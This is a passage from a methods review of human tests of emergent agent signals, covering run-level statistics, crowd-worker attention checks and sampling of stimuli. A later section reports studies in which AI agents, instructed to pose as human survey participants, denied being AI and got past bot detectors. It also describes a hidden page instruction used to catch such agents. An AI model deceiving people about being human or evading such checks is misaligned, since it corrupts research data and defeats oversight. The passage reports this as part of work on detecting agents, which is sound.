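Participants chose the target in 1,045 of the 1,496 answers about the agents' maps (69.9%) and in 393 of the 597 answers about the language-model map (65.8%). Tucker and colleagues compared the two rates with a chi-square test, which treats all 2,093 answers as independent. The result was χ² = 3.21 and p = 0.073, just above the usual threshold of 0.05. Leaving out the first run, whose agents had failed in training, gave χ² = 16.15 and p < 0.0001.

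One run could change the p-value this much because the test counted its 294 answers as separate pieces of evidence, even though they all came from maps of one badly arranged set of tokens. A researcher who wants to know how the training method usually performs has five results: 49.3%, 76.1%, 70.3%, 79.0% and 74.1%.

Their mean is 69.8% and their standard deviation is 11.9 percentage points. The standard error of the mean is the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of runs:

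11.9 / √5 = 5.3 points

With only five values, Student's t distribution gives a 95% interval that extends 2.78 standard errors on each side of the mean, from about 55% to 84%. Treating the 1,496 answers as independent would have given a much narrower interval, from 67.5% to 72.2%.

Tucker and colleagues report a standard error of 5% for the average, which matches the calculation by runs. They then give the chi-square test on individual answers.

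| Comparison | Answers as units | Runs as units |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All five runs and chance (50%) | p < 0.0001 | t = 3.7, p = 0.02 |
| All five runs and the language-model map (65.8%) | p = 0.073 | t = 0.7, p = 0.5 |
| Four runs and the language-model map (65.8%) | p < 0.0001 | t = 4.9, p = 0.02 |

Taking runs as the units also accounts for shared workers, because each worker saw maps from only one source. In that column, the score for the language-model map is treated as fixed, although it has a standard error of about 2 points if its 597 answers were independent. Including that error would not change any of the conclusions.

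Averaged over all five runs, the method does better than guessing, but there is no good evidence that it does better than the language-model map, because the 4-point gap is smaller than the uncertainty about the average run.

Even the result against chance depends on the assumption that accuracies of different runs follow a normal curve. Five values, one of them 20 points below the mean, are too few to check this. A test that counts only how many runs land above 50% doesn't need this assumption, but it takes at least six runs to reach the 5% threshold. If each run were equally likely to land above or below 50%, five runs would all land on the same side one time in 16, or about 6% of the time.

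People could still clearly read something in the maps from each of the four successful runs. The lowest-scoring run reached 70% on 296 answers, about seven standard errors above chance if the answers were independent. It is uncertain whether the same would hold for new agents trained by the same method.

### How 1,496 answers become 75

The same data give an estimate of ρ. A single answer with an accuracy of 70% has a variance of 0.70 × 0.30 = 0.21, so a standard error of 5.3 points (a variance of 0.0028) requires 0.21/0.0028 = 75 independent answers. The design effect is therefore 1,496/75, or about 20. With about 299 answers per run, solving 1 + 298ρ = 20 gives ρ = 0.064.

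Even a correlation (ρ) as small as 0.064 limits what more answers could have achieved. As the number of answers per run grows, the five runs together approach the equivalent of 5/ρ, or about 79, independent answers. Tucker and colleagues already had the equivalent of 75, so a million more workers would have added the equivalent of about four.

Almost all of this correlation comes from the failed run. Without that run, the standard error of the mean is 1.8 points, ρ falls to about 0.004, and the remaining 1,202 answers give as much information as about 560 independent answers. The four successful runs differ only a little more than chance variation in the answers would produce (p is about 0.09). The five results look more like a mixture of runs that work, with about 75% of answers correct, and runs that don't, with 50% correct, than like draws from one bell curve. In a mixture, the most important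 thing to estimate is how often training fails, and one failure in five runs is compatible with any failure rate from 0.5% to 72%.

### Leaving out the failed run

There is a good case for leaving out the first run, because its low reward was visible before any worker saw a map. A team that wanted readable agents would have replaced the pair by training another, which took about four minutes. The first pair's score is therefore weak evidence about the pairs that people would use.

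Tucker and colleagues describe looking into the first run because its human accuracy was at chance, and then finding the low reward, so the test result itself prompted the decision to call the run an outlier. If a successfully trained run had scored 50%, they might have looked into it too and found some other reason to exclude it. They also don't say how low the reward must be for a run to count as failed. One of their two observations, that the tokens for animals and vehicles had not separated, would be a poor reason for exclusion. The test with people measures nearly the same thing, so dropping runs for that reason would almost guarantee a good score.

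The paper reports both analyses and every run's accuracy. Its conclusion that the agents' maps "significantly outperformed" the language-model map holds for the four runs even when each run counts as one data point. However, that conclusion covers only agents that train successfully, a restriction chosen after the results were in.

A fair rule would depend only on the agents' reward, and the researchers would write it down before collecting any answers. For example, they could train pairs until 20 had reached 90% of the maximum reward, show people maps from all 20, and report how many other pairs had failed. A user could then estimate from the average accuracy how well people would understand a successful pair, and from the failure count how many attempts it would take to train one.

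### A model with several sources of variation

Averaging by run throws away detail about workers and images. A mixed logistic model keeps it. The model predicts the log-odds of a correct answer, which are 0 when the probability is 50%:

log(p / (1 − p)) = β + run + signal + image pair + worker

The constant β is the overall level. Each of the other terms is an adjustment, such as +0.4 for an easy image pair or −0.7 for a careless worker. The model treats the adjustments of each kind as random draws from a normal curve centred on zero and estimates the curve's width. If runs differ a lot, the interval around β widens, as it did in the calculation with five runs. To compare two methods, researchers add a term for the method and let its effect vary between image pairs and between any workers who see both methods.

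A mixed model can't make up for a small sample at any level. If results are normally distributed across runs, the five runs in the 2021 test are compatible with a true standard deviation of 7 to 34 points. With four class pairs, the model's estimate of how much pairs differ would be even less certain.

The 2017 analysis by Lazaridou and colleagues included effects for participants and words but not for image pairs, although ten people rated each pair. It couldn't include an effect for training runs because it covered only one trained sender.

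It is also unclear what the random effects for words allowed to vary. The regression predicted which image a participant chose, not whether the choice was correct, so the simplest random effect lets a word shift choices towards one image position, such as the left. Letting some words be easier than others requires a random slope, which allows the link between target and choice to differ between words. *Experiments with More Than One Random Factor* (Judd, Westfall and Kenny, 2017) shows that this second kind of variation determines the uncertainty about an effect when each word appears in every condition.

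Lazaridou and colleagues reported a z of 16.75, which suggests that the model left out the slopes. Treating all 2,980 answers as independent would give a z of about 19. If accuracy had varied between words with a standard deviation of 15 points, the 30 answers per word would have produced a design effect of 4 and a z of about 10. The reported z could also mean that the words were almost equally easy, but that seems unlikely for a list in which *fence* had to cover a patch of land. People would be well above chance in both cases, but the true uncertainty is probably larger than the reported z implies.

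The 2021 runs allow a rough estimate of how much a second sender's score might have differed. If scores under the 2017 method varied between runs as much as they did under the 2021 method, the difference between two runs would have a standard deviation of about 17 points. If they varied only as much as in the four successful runs, the standard deviation would be about 5 points. The smaller figure may be more accurate because the 2017 agents had labelling lessons and reached perfect communication, but nobody has measured how much the 2017 method varies between runs.

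### Images and signals as a sample

Researchers usually accept that the people in an experiment are a sample and that others might answer differently, but they are less used to thinking of images and words this way. The psychologist Herbert Clark made the argument that words are a sample too influential in 1973, when he criticised studies that drew conclusions about language in general from a few words. He called this mistake the "language-as-fixed-effect fallacy". Judd, Westfall and Kenny proposed mixed models as a general remedy in *Treating stimuli as a random factor in social psychology* (2012) and applied them to well-known data sets.

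Researchers who ignore differences between stimuli (the words, faces or images that participants respond to) will too often find significant effects that disappear with new stimuli. Adding participants doesn't solve this problem. Judd and colleagues consider a design with eight stimuli, each belonging to one of two conditions, where differences between stimuli make up 30% of the variance. By their formula, the power to detect a medium-sized effect can't rise above about 20%, however many people take part. They cite an analysis of one research area where studies averaged 80 participants and 12 stimuli, and suggest that researchers may wrongly think power depends mainly on the number of participants.

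The 2021 test used four of the 24 possible animal-vehicle pairs. If accuracy varied across the 24 pairs with a standard deviation of 10 points, choosing four at random would add a standard error of 4.6 points to the average. The calculation by runs leaves this error out if all five runs used the same four pairs, as the description of the test suggests. Including it would raise the standard error from 5.3 to about 7 points. Four pairs also contain at most eight of the ten classes, so at least two tokens in each code never served as the red dot.

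The objection is weaker for comparisons than for single scores. Raaijmakers and Schrijnemakers (1999), in *How to deal with 'the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy'*, point out that experimenters can control differences between items by matching or counterbalancing them. If people see the agents' map and the language-model map with the same pairs, a hard pair lowers both scores, so its effect on the difference between them largely cancels out. This doesn't happen when a single score is compared with 50%.

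In *Stimulus Plots*, Simonsohn (2025) argues that researchers have thought about stimuli the wrong way since the 1960s. He, Andres Montealegre and Ioannis Evangelidis propose choosing stimuli to make sure that effects occur for the supposed reason, rather than to represent all the stimuli that might have been used. Five to ten well-chosen stimuli can then be more than enough, and researchers should show the result for each one.

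One of his examples is a study of whether people find it more acceptable to reveal someone's secret if the wrongdoing was intentional. On average across 20 pairs of stories, they did, but nearly half of the pairs showed no such effect. The average also didn't show that the largest effect came from a pair about a man who had cut himself, either on purpose or while chopping vegetables, where participants may have wanted to get him help rather than punish him.

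A selection test could hide the same kind of problem. If people scored 95% on one class pair and 62% on the other three, the average would still be about 70%, and the high score might come from something peculiar about that pair's position on the map. *Stimulus Sampling and Social Psychological Experimentation* (1999) made the related point that using too few stimuli can make it unclear what an experiment has measured, as well as how widely the result applies.

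Which advice to follow depends on the claim. Simonsohn's advice is convincing for the claim that people succeed because similar tokens lie close together, since testing it calls for a few pairs chosen to rule out other explanations. But human accuracy is an average over signals and images, and readers will assume it applies to ones that nobody tested. Supporting that broader claim requires a larger sample, drawn by a stated rule, and four pairs are slightly fewer than even Simonsohn recommends.

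The same reasoning applies to replications. *Replicating Studies in Which Samples of Participants Respond to Samples of Stimuli* recommends using new but comparable stimuli, and often more of them, so that a quirk of the original set can't produce the same result twice. A replication of the 2021 test should therefore use new class pairs and newly trained agents as well as new workers.

### What small pilots can settle

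The later drawing pilot, with six participants, was large enough for its main finding. Distinguishing an accuracy of 38% from a chance level of 10% takes only about 13 independent answers. The pilot had 180 answers in each setting, which would be enough even with a large design effect.

Its finer comparisons are less certain. Telling 38.3% from 37.2%, the scores for sketches with 20 and 50 lines, would take about 30,500 independent answers per group. The larger gap between 23.9% and 38.9% in the last two settings is also hard to interpret, because the sketches in each setting came from a single training run. If runs vary by 12 points, as in the 2021 test, two runs of the same method could easily differ by 15 points.

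Fifteen participants in the flag experiment were likewise enough to show that people did better than guessing. But they all read descriptions by GPT-4o, so even 150 participants would not have shown how well people read languages invented by other models.

### Dividing a fixed budget

Suppose that a team can afford 1,500 answers and that its method varies between runs as much as the 2021 method did, with ρ = 0.064. The precision of the average then depends heavily on the number of runs:

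| Training runs | Answers per run | Worth in independent answers | Standard error (points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1,500 | 16 | 11.6 |
| 5 | 300 | 75 | 5.3 |
| 15 | 100 | 205 | 3.2 |
| 50 | 30 | 525 | 2.0 |
| 150 | 10 | 950 | 1.5 |

More runs would have added little training time. Training 50 pairs at four minutes each would have kept one desktop computer busy for a little over three hours. Tucker and colleagues paid workers $0.03 per answer, so 1,500 answers cost $45 before the platform's fees.

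If each run costs as much as k answers, the best number of answers per run is:

√(k(1 − ρ)/ρ)

With ρ = 0.064, the best number of answers per run is 12 if a run costs as much as 10 answers, and 38 if it costs as much as 100. The 300 answers per run in 2021 would have been the best number only if training a pair had cost as much as about 6,000 answers, or $180. If ρ were 0.004, as among the four successful runs, the best number would be about 160 for a run that costs as much as 100 answers. A team that doesn't know ρ could start with ten runs and 30 answers for each, then decide how to spend the rest of its budget.

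The number of runs needed also depends on the comparison. With a standard deviation of 11.9 points between runs, five runs give 80% power to distinguish an average of 70% from chance. Distinguishing 70% from a fixed score of 66% would take about 70 runs. If a rule set in advance excludes failed runs and the rest have a standard deviation of 3.7 points, nine runs would be enough for the second comparison.

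Within each run, the answers should cover as many signals and image pairs as possible. Spreading ten people's answers over ten image pairs averages out the quirks of each pair, which would affect all ten answers if everyone judged the same one. *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) supports this with simulated pairs of studies that each had the same budget. Results were more stable when studies collected one rating for each document than when they collected two ratings for each of half as many documents.

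Other research seems to recommend the opposite. Card and colleagues suggest using more workers per item, and Pandita and colleagues advise dataset builders to consider collecting more ratings per item. Much of the disagreement comes from differences in what the researchers want to measure. Pandita and colleagues often wanted to measure the spread of opinion about each item, such as the share of people who find a comment offensive, which can't be done with one rating per item. When they measured simple accuracy in their comments data, the design that needed the fewest ratings in total to give a significant result used one per item. Human accuracy averaged over many signals is closer to this measure than to a spread of opinion.

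Judd and colleagues offer two rules of thumb for choosing which sample to enlarge. When two levels vary about equally but their samples differ greatly in size, enlarging the smaller sample helps more. Adding 10 to a sample of 10, for example, helps much more than adding 10 to a sample of 300. When one thing exists only inside another, as an emergent signal exists only in the code of its run, it is usually better to enlarge the outer sample, here the number of runs.

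They also describe a way to use more images without tiring participants. An experiment could split thirty people into three groups of ten and give each group a different 15 images to judge. Each person would do the same amount of work as if all thirty judged the same 15, but the experiment would cover 45 images.

It is usually best to recruit many workers and ask each for a few answers. If answers from the same worker have a correlation of ρ = 0.1, 1,500 answers from 300 workers would give about as much information as 1,070 independent answers, while 1,500 answers from 30 workers would give about as much as 250. Each worker has to read the instructions, so asking for a handful of answers is more sensible than asking for one.

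For the 2021 test, 1,500 answers could have covered 30 runs with 50 answers each. In every run, each of the ten tokens would serve as the red dot five times, with a different distractor class and a different worker each time. Under the same assumptions, the standard error of the average would be about 2.4 points, less than half the error Tucker and colleagues obtained. But five answers per token would not show whether a particular token is clear. A team that also wants scores for single signals should pick two or three runs at random before seeing any results, and collect at least 30 more answers for each token in those runs.

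## Whether crowd workers' answers can be trusted

More answers make an average more precise, but only if people looked at the signal before they answered. A crowd worker who clicks at random finishes sooner and usually earns the same. With two images, a random click is right half the time, so researchers can't tell from a single answer whether the worker was careless.

### How random clicks lower the score

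Suppose a share c of the answers are random clicks, and attentive people choose the target with probability q. The observed accuracy is then:

p = (1 − c)q + c/2

An accuracy of 70% in a two-image test can have very different causes. If every worker paid attention, the signals were unclear and workers read them correctly 70% of the time. If a third of the answers were random guesses, attentive workers read the signals correctly 80% of the time, because 2/3 × 80% + 1/3 × 50% = 70%. The signals could even have been perfectly clear, with 60% of the answers random.

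Random clicks can't lift a score above 50%, so they don't undermine the finding that people got some information from the signals in the 2017 and 2021 tests. But they do affect comparisons between groups of workers. In the 2021 test, one group judged the agents' maps and scored 70%, while another judged the language-model map and scored 66%. If attentive people would have scored 75% on both, random clicks could explain the whole gap, making up 20% of answers in the first group and 37% in the second.

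### Catch trials

A catch trial has an obvious answer and appears among the real trials without warning. Attentive people almost always get it right, while random clickers miss it half the time. Doubling the share of missed catch trials therefore estimates c.

Catch trials help distinguish between two explanations for a score of 70%. If workers miss almost none of them, the signals are unclear. If they miss 17%, about a third of the answers are careless guesses, because a guess between two images is wrong half the time. In that case, workers' careful answers are correct 80% of the time.

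The right answer to a catch trial must not depend on an emergent signal. Otherwise, dropping the people who fail it would raise accuracy just by selecting people who understand the signals. For the 2017 survey, a suitable catch trial would have been the word *dolphin* with a photograph of a dolphin and one of a truck. For the 2021 maps, the researchers could have put the red dot on top of the dot labelled "dog" and shown a dog and a truck.

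Researchers often exclude workers who fail catch trials, which have obvious answers, and the pass mark affects how many random clickers remain. Someone who clicks at random has a 50% chance of getting at least two of three catch trials right, but only a 19% chance of getting at least four of five. If a third of the workers click at random and the rest read the signals correctly 80% of the time, accuracy would be 70% without exclusions, 74% with the two-of-three rule and 77% with the four-of-five rule. Requiring five of five would raise it to 79.5%, but would also exclude about one in ten attentive workers if they get 2% of catch trials wrong.

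Catch trials can still miss a common kind of carelessness. A worker may answer the easy trials properly but click at random on the unclear ones, where thinking takes effort and seems pointless. This makes the estimate of c too low.

### Agreement, correctness and repeatability

If several people judge the same signal with the same two images, researchers can also check whether they agree. Two people who guess will agree half the time, so the usual measure, Cohen's kappa, subtracts chance agreement:

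κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce, and 1 means perfect agreement.

Workers' agreement, measured by kappa, can differ even when their accuracy is the same. Suppose each worker independently has a 70% chance of reading any given signal correctly. Two workers will both be right 49% of the time and both wrong 9% of the time, so they agree 58% of the time. With chance agreement at 50%, kappa is (0.58 − 0.50)/0.50 = 0.16. If instead 40% of the signals are clear to everyone and workers guess on the rest, accuracy is still 70%. But two workers now agree on all of the clear signals and half of the others, or 70% in total, so kappa is 0.40.

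In general, if people read signal i correctly with probability pᵢ, kappa is the average of (2pᵢ − 1)² over all signals, provided the target appears equally often on each side. The table shows kappa for four tests that would all have a reported score of 70%. The last column gives the expected correlation between the per-signal scores of two separate groups of ten people.

| What lies behind an accuracy of 70% | Kappa | Correlation with ten new people |
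| --- | --- | --- |
| People read every signal correctly 70% of the time | 0.16 | 0 |
| 40% of signals are clear to all, and people guess on the rest | 0.40 | 0.80 |
| 70% of signals are clear to all, and everyone misreads the rest | 1 | 1 |
| Attentive people read every signal correctly 80% of the time, and a third of answers are random | 0.16 | 0 |

In the third row, people agree perfectly but are wrong about 30% of the signals, so agreement doesn't show that their answers are correct. This happens when a word suggests the distractor to everybody.

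The average score can be repeatable even when the differences between signals are not. In the first row, a second group would also score about 70%, but the signals that looked clearest in the first group would do no better than the rest, because no signal is really clearer than another.

The first and last rows have the same accuracy, kappa and correlation, so these numbers can't show whether the signals or the workers were at fault. Catch trials can show this, and checking how well each worker agrees with the others also helps. If the random clicks all come from a third of the workers, the attentive workers will agree with each other fairly well (a kappa of 0.36), and the random clickers will agree with other workers only as often as chance predicts.

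### Pay and screening in the 2017 and 2021 tests

The pay in the 2021 test gave workers little reason to study the maps of dots. Tucker and colleagues paid $0.03 per task, and the average task took 58.9 seconds, so workers earned about $1.84 an hour. Even the $0.05 promised in the on-screen notice would have come to only about $3 an hour.

The researchers checked the 253 workers only by their completion times, with a cut-off of three standard deviations from the mean. They describe no catch trials, practice trials or minimum record of approved work.

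A rule of this kind may not exclude any of the workers who click too quickly. With a mean of 58.9 seconds, the lower limit is above zero only if the standard deviation is below about 20 seconds. In one of the better-screened experiments described below, the standard deviation was 37% of the mean. If times in the 2021 test varied by the same proportion, the lower limit would have been negative, and the rule would have kept an answer given after one second, unless the researchers applied it to the logarithms of the times.

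The scores put some limit on how careless the workers can have been. Workers who saw maps from the best training run chose correctly 79% of the time, so at most 42% of their answers can have been random. Across all five runs, at most 60% can have been.

Workers gave about eight answers each, too few to judge any one worker reliably, but one catch trial per worker would have been enough to estimate c, the share of careless answers, for the whole group. If a third of the answers were careless, the estimate would have had a standard error of about five percentage points. At $0.03 each, the 253 catch trials would have cost less than $8.

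Agreement between workers also can't be measured for single photographs. The researchers tested 80 examples of each of the four class pairs for every map source and kept about 300 answers for each training run, or roughly one answer per example.

The 2017 survey is better in this respect, since ten people rated each pair, and Lazaridou and colleagues could have calculated kappa from the votes. They don't report kappa, pay or any screening. The perfect score for *dolphin* is weak evidence that the raters were paying attention, because if a third of the answers had been random, a perfectly clear word would still have received ten correct votes 16% of the time.

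### Two-image tests of vision networks

Researchers have checked crowd workers much more strictly in two-image tests of single units in image-recognition networks. In these tests, people see reference images instead of a signal and choose between two new images.

The first of these tests, reported in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020), took place in a laboratory, with 10 people in one experiment and 23 in another. In the first experiment, participants chose correctly 92% of the time when the reference images were photographs and 82% of the time when they were synthetic images designed to activate the unit. In catch trials, where one of the two new images was a copy of a reference image, participants answered incorrectly in 2 of 180 trials in the first experiment and 13 of 736 in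 the second. By the doubling rule, about 2% and 4% of answers were careless.

Borowski and colleagues also repeated some trials at the end of the first experiment, and people mostly gave the same answers again when they had reference images. But many said they remembered the trials. Asking the same person twice can therefore make a result look more repeatable than it is, and only testing new people avoids this problem.

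In *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) repeated their laboratory comparison on Amazon Mechanical Turk, with 130 new participants for each type of reference image. The workers again scored higher with photographs (84%) than with synthetic images (65%), but these scores were 8 and 17 points lower than in the laboratory.

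Random clicking at a single rate can't explain both drops, because it would take 19% careless answers to turn 92% into 84% but 53% to turn 82% into 65%. The online test covered only some of the original units, which may account for part of the difference. Workers who saw synthetic images also answered faster than people in the laboratory had, so they may have put less effort into the harder task. The crowd workers' results still showed that photographs help more, although the percentages were lower than in the laboratory.

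The main experiment in the same paper used a harder task. Workers saw two copies of one photograph, each with a square patch hiding a different part, and had to say which copy would activate the unit more. To count, they had to pass five checks, which the researchers had set before collecting data:

- They got every trial in a practice block right within five attempts.
- They got at least two of three catch trials right.
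- They did not choose the same side every time.
- They spent at least 20 seconds on the instructions.
- They took between 90 and 900 seconds in total.

Of the 323 workers who took part, 250 passed. They were right about 67% of the time with synthetic images and 60% of the time with no reference images. The researchers also took the test themselves, since they could be sure they were paying attention. They scored only one to six points higher than the workers, so carelessness can't have lowered the workers' scores by much.

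Agreement was modest, with a kappa of at most 0.40. It was highest between people and a program that predicted where people would look and chose the copy whose patch hid the less eye-catching part. People can evidently agree because of something in the images, even if they have not understood what the unit responds to.

For their 2023 comparison of nine networks, Zimmermann and colleagues admitted only workers with at least 2,000 approved tasks and an approval rate of 99%. They aimed to pay $15 an hour and required workers to pass at least four of five catch trials. Even so, only 76,000 of the 133,310 trials came from sessions that passed every check. Another 10,570 came from sessions that failed only because the worker had taken part before. Excluding those, 38% of the remaining 122,740 trials came from sessions that failed some other check.

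One failed check disqualified a whole session, including any careful answers in it, so the share of random answers could be lower than 38%. Screening was still needed, even with decent pay and workers who had good records. If 38% of the answers in the 2021 test of emergent signals had been random clicks, the measured accuracy of 70% would mean that attentive people were right 82% of the time.

| Test | Participants from | Pay per hour | Checks on attention | Human accuracy |
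| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lazaridou and colleagues, 2017 | CrowdFlower | Not reported | None reported | 68% |
| Tucker and colleagues, 2021 | Mechanical Turk | $1.84 | Completion time | 70% |
| Borowski and colleagues, 2020 | Laboratory | €10 or €15 | Catch trials | 92% with photographs, 82% with synthetic images |
| Zimmermann and colleagues, 2021, main experiment | Mechanical Turk | $12 to $18 | Five checks | About 67% with synthetic images |
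| Zimmermann and colleagues, 2023 | Mechanical Turk | $15 (target) | Work record, practice, catch trials, time, side | About 80% with photographs |

The vision tests measured different things with different images, so their accuracies don't show how readable emergent signals are. The tests are still a useful standard for screening, particularly for reporting how much data it removed. *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with MAgnitude Constrained Optimization* (2023) ran another such test with 191 people recruited on Prolific, a platform for research participants, and paid them $1.40 for about seven minutes, or $12 an hour.

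### Language models in crowd work

Another problem has appeared since these tests were run, because workers can now have a language model answer for them. The evidence so far comes mostly from written answers. In *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) surveyed 250 participants, in five groups, about drones and privacy in July and August 2025. They used typing records, pasted text and the answers themselves to judge who had used a model. They suspected fewer than 10% of participants on Prolific and more than 80% on Mechanical Turk, although everyone had an approval rate above 98% and the pay was $15 an hour.

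Xu and Malkin could not confirm who had used a language model, and each group had only about 50 people. But the gap between the platforms is too large to be sampling error, and it fits the older research they review, including Peer and colleagues' finding of worse data on Mechanical Turk than on Prolific or CloudResearch. They also cite an estimate by Veselovsky and colleagues that 33–46% of Mechanical Turk workers used a language model to summarise texts.

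Simple countermeasures had mixed results. Xu and Malkin asked 50 Prolific participants not to use AI, and none appeared to use it. But fewer than five people in the comparable group had appeared to use it, so chance could easily explain the difference. On Mechanical Turk, disabling copy and paste led to worse data.

These percentages don't apply to a two-image test, where consulting a chatbot would take a worker longer than guessing. Pasting in a chatbot's answer saves effort only when the task is longer, such as writing a paragraph. The more serious threat to a click test is an agent that reads the page, operates the browser and completes the whole task on its own.

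When the 2017 and 2021 results were collected, crowd workers had no general-purpose AI that could look at two photographs and a map and choose sensibly, so such an AI could not have distorted those results. A simple script could have clicked at random, but random answers would have lowered accuracy, just as careless human answers do.

### An AI in the participant's place

Human accuracy is meant to measure how well people understand the signals. If an AI answers for a crowd worker, the test instead measures whether one machine can interpret another's signals, which the trained receiver has already shown.

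Workers who secretly use AI to answer can make human accuracy look too high, the opposite of the error caused by carelessness. In the flag experiment by Carmeli and colleagues, people scored 31% on the descriptions meant to be hard for outsiders, while an equally uninformed GPT-4o receiver scored 53%. If GPT-4o had secretly given 30% of the answers, the reported human accuracy would have been about 38%. In a two-image test, people would appear to score 70% on signals they cannot read at all if half of the answers came from an AI that reads the signals correctly 90% of the time.

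Data that includes answers from AI agents would look good on the usual checks. An AI that can see the images will get the obvious catch trials right, which lowers the estimate of careless answers. Copies of the same model will tend to choose the same image, which raises kappa. If the next batch of workers contains just as many agents, the result will repeat.

Researchers disagree about how often AI agents take part in studies. *Cheap, open agents make LLM pollution harder to mitigate* (Rilla, Nussberger and colleagues, 2026) cites Westwood's 2025 demonstration that agents can keep up a consistent persona and get past standard checks. It also cites 2026 estimates that agents are still rare on most platforms. Xu and Malkin found none among their participants in 2025.

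Rilla and colleagues argue that low numbers now are a poor guide to the future because agents have become so cheap. They had nine agents complete a survey 40 times each. Three used freely downloadable models on a desktop computer and, apart from the hardware, cost only electricity. The cheapest commercial options cost 4 to 5 cents per survey. They don't claim that using agents this way would be profitable on a large scale, but someone running a free agent could find even a three-cent task worth doing.

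### Which safeguards catch agents

Every agent in that experiment failed at least one check, but no single check reliably caught them all. Some checks were useless. Cloudflare, a service that detects automated traffic, let through all 360 runs. Other checks always caught certain agents but never the rest. An instruction hidden in a cut-off part of the page, where people couldn't see it, caught all five agents that used a free browser tool but none of the four fully commercial ones. Google's reCAPTCHA v3, which scores how human a visitor's behaviour seems, caught two of those four on every run. A log of attempts to paste text caught the other two.

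Together, these three checks would have caught every agent every time, but two of them depend on written answers. The hidden instruction told the agent to insert planted content into its response, and pasting can be logged only if there is a text box to paste into. In a test that consists only of clicks, Perplexity Comet, one of the commercial agents, would have passed all three checks.

Rilla and colleagues compared the agents with 3,242 human participants and found that the content of the agents' written answers distinguished them from people far more clearly than their timing or ratings did. The free agents' text was especially easy to tell from people's, even though their response times were closer to human ones than the commercial agents' were.

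A two-image test could ask participants, after the last trial, to explain in a sentence or two how they chose. Asking at the end avoids changing how they approach the images. Their explanations would help show whether they were reading the signal or just picking the brighter photograph.

Asking participants whether they are an AI works only on agents whose operators haven't told them to lie. When Xu and Malkin tested Claude, Gemini and Perplexity agents, the agents often identified themselves as AI and refused surveys not meant for them. Rilla and colleagues instructed their nine agents to pose as human, and only one regularly admitted to using AI, in 40% of its runs.

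The survey page can also reveal the answer. *The Race between Agentic AI Capabilities and Data Quality Control* (2026) raises the possibility that agents pass attention checks by exploiting clues in how a survey page is built instead of reasoning about the question. In a two-image test, a file name such as "target_horse.jpg" would identify the correct image. Neutral file names and a random image order in the page's code help avoid such clues and take almost no effort.

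Watching some of the participants is more convincing than any of these measures. A team could run most of its test online and have a small group do the same trials in a supervised room, without phones or a browser. Twenty people with 40 trials each would give 800 answers. Even if answers from the same person had a correlation of 0.1, the standard error of the group's accuracy would be about 3.6 points, small enough to notice if the online score were off by ten points or more. A much higher supervised score would point to careless online workers, while a much lower one would suggest that some of the online participants were not people.

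## What a right or wrong choice says about understanding

An attentive participant can choose the right image without knowing how the agents use a signal, or choose the wrong one even if the code would take only an hour to learn.

### Right answers without the agents' rule

Participants in the 2017 survey could link *dolphin* to the sea by association. Someone who ignores what the word means but knows that the sender has a different word for vehicles can also choose the sea over a truck by elimination. But if the sender uses *dolphin* for any scene with water, and the choice is between the sea and a toy dolphin on a shelf, association would lead people to the toy, and elimination would not help.

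People can even use general knowledge to choose the right image when part of the message is false. In *Cross-Domain Image Captioning with Discriminative Finetuning*, Dessì, Bevilacqua and colleagues (2023) showed people captions written by a program. One caption wrongly called an avatar a bird, but it also mentioned a pink nose, which was enough for a participant to find the right image among ten.

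More answers on ordinary pairs do little to distinguish these routes from real knowledge of the code. If people who know the rule are right 95% of the time and people who rely on association are right 90% of the time, 20 right answers in a row are only about 3 times as likely from someone who knows the rule. On a pair where association points to the distractor, people who rely on it might be right 20% of the time, so a single right answer is almost 5 times as likely from someone who knows the rule.

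### Partners who succeed with opposite readings

Two agents can succeed in every one of thousands of rounds and still disagree about what a signal means. In *Successful Misunderstandings*, Kondylidis, Yaman and colleagues (2025) simulated two agents in separate rooms. The sender sees a red or green light and sends a made-up word to the receiver, which can't see the light and opens or closes a switch. One action is right for red and the other for green, but the agents aren't told which. Both gain a point when the receiver acts correctly and lose one when it doesn't. The sender never sees what the receiver did. The agents take both roles, and they learn only from the points.

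After 10,000 rounds, pairs of agents earned the full reward with about two words. Kondylidis and colleagues then checked whether the sender would have reacted to its own word as the receiver did. It would have done so in only 49% of rounds, averaged over 1,000 repetitions of the experiment. The reactions matched almost always in about 40% of the repetitions and almost never in another 40%.

For example, suppose the right move is to open the switch when the light is red and close it when the light is green. Agent A says *wa* for red, and agent B opens the switch on hearing it. When they swap roles, B says *wa* for green, and A closes the switch on hearing it. They win every round, even though A says *wa* when the light is red and reacts to *wa* as if the light were green.

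The problem appears when a new agent, C, joins A and B. C hears *wa* for red from A and for green from B, so no single response to *wa* works with both. When a third agent joined the trained pairs, the average reward was still only 0.80 after another 10,000 rounds, so about one round in ten failed.

Three agents that all played with each other from the start avoided the misunderstanding. C can react to *wa* in only one way, so A and B have to use it for the same colour, and the same is true of every other pair. These agents agreed in 98% of rounds and later coped with a fourth agent. But when two of the three never played each other, opposite readings returned in half of the rounds.

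The simulations involved no people, and their separate rooms are an extreme case of partners perceiving the world differently. In a selection test, the participant sees the target that the sender saw. Still, the simulations show that partners can always succeed without agreeing on what their signals mean. They also suggest checking for agreement by testing a signal with new partners and in both roles.

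### Inference in ordinary conversation

People also use context to understand each other, so it may seem unfair to discount a right answer because someone inferred it. *Are Multimodal Large Language Models Pragmatically Competent Listeners* (Junker, Ali and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from a game with three colour patches. The speaker typed "orange", which fitted two of them. The listener chose correctly, presumably because the speaker would have called the other matching patch "red".

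In *Shaping Shared Languages*, Kouwenhoven and colleagues cite Millière and Rathkopf's argument that how a system solves a task does not count against its understanding, as long as the solution generalises.

This is a good defence of inference, but a single choice doesn't show whether someone could interpret the sender's signals in other cases. The listener in the colour game could have said which patch "red" would have meant, and could have used "orange" correctly with three other patches. A participant who links *dolphin* to the sea may not be able to do anything similar with the sender's other words. Whether the inference amounts to understanding depends on how well it works for new images.

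### Wrong answers from beginners

A beginner's wrong answers are weak evidence that people can't learn a code. In a two-image test, people who had never seen Chinese characters would score close to 50% on most of them, though more than a billion people can read them.

Mihai and Hare tried, on a small scale, to find out whether practice helps. In their drawing pilot, a second group of six people played the same games as the first six, but after each choice the page showed them whether they were right and which image was the target.

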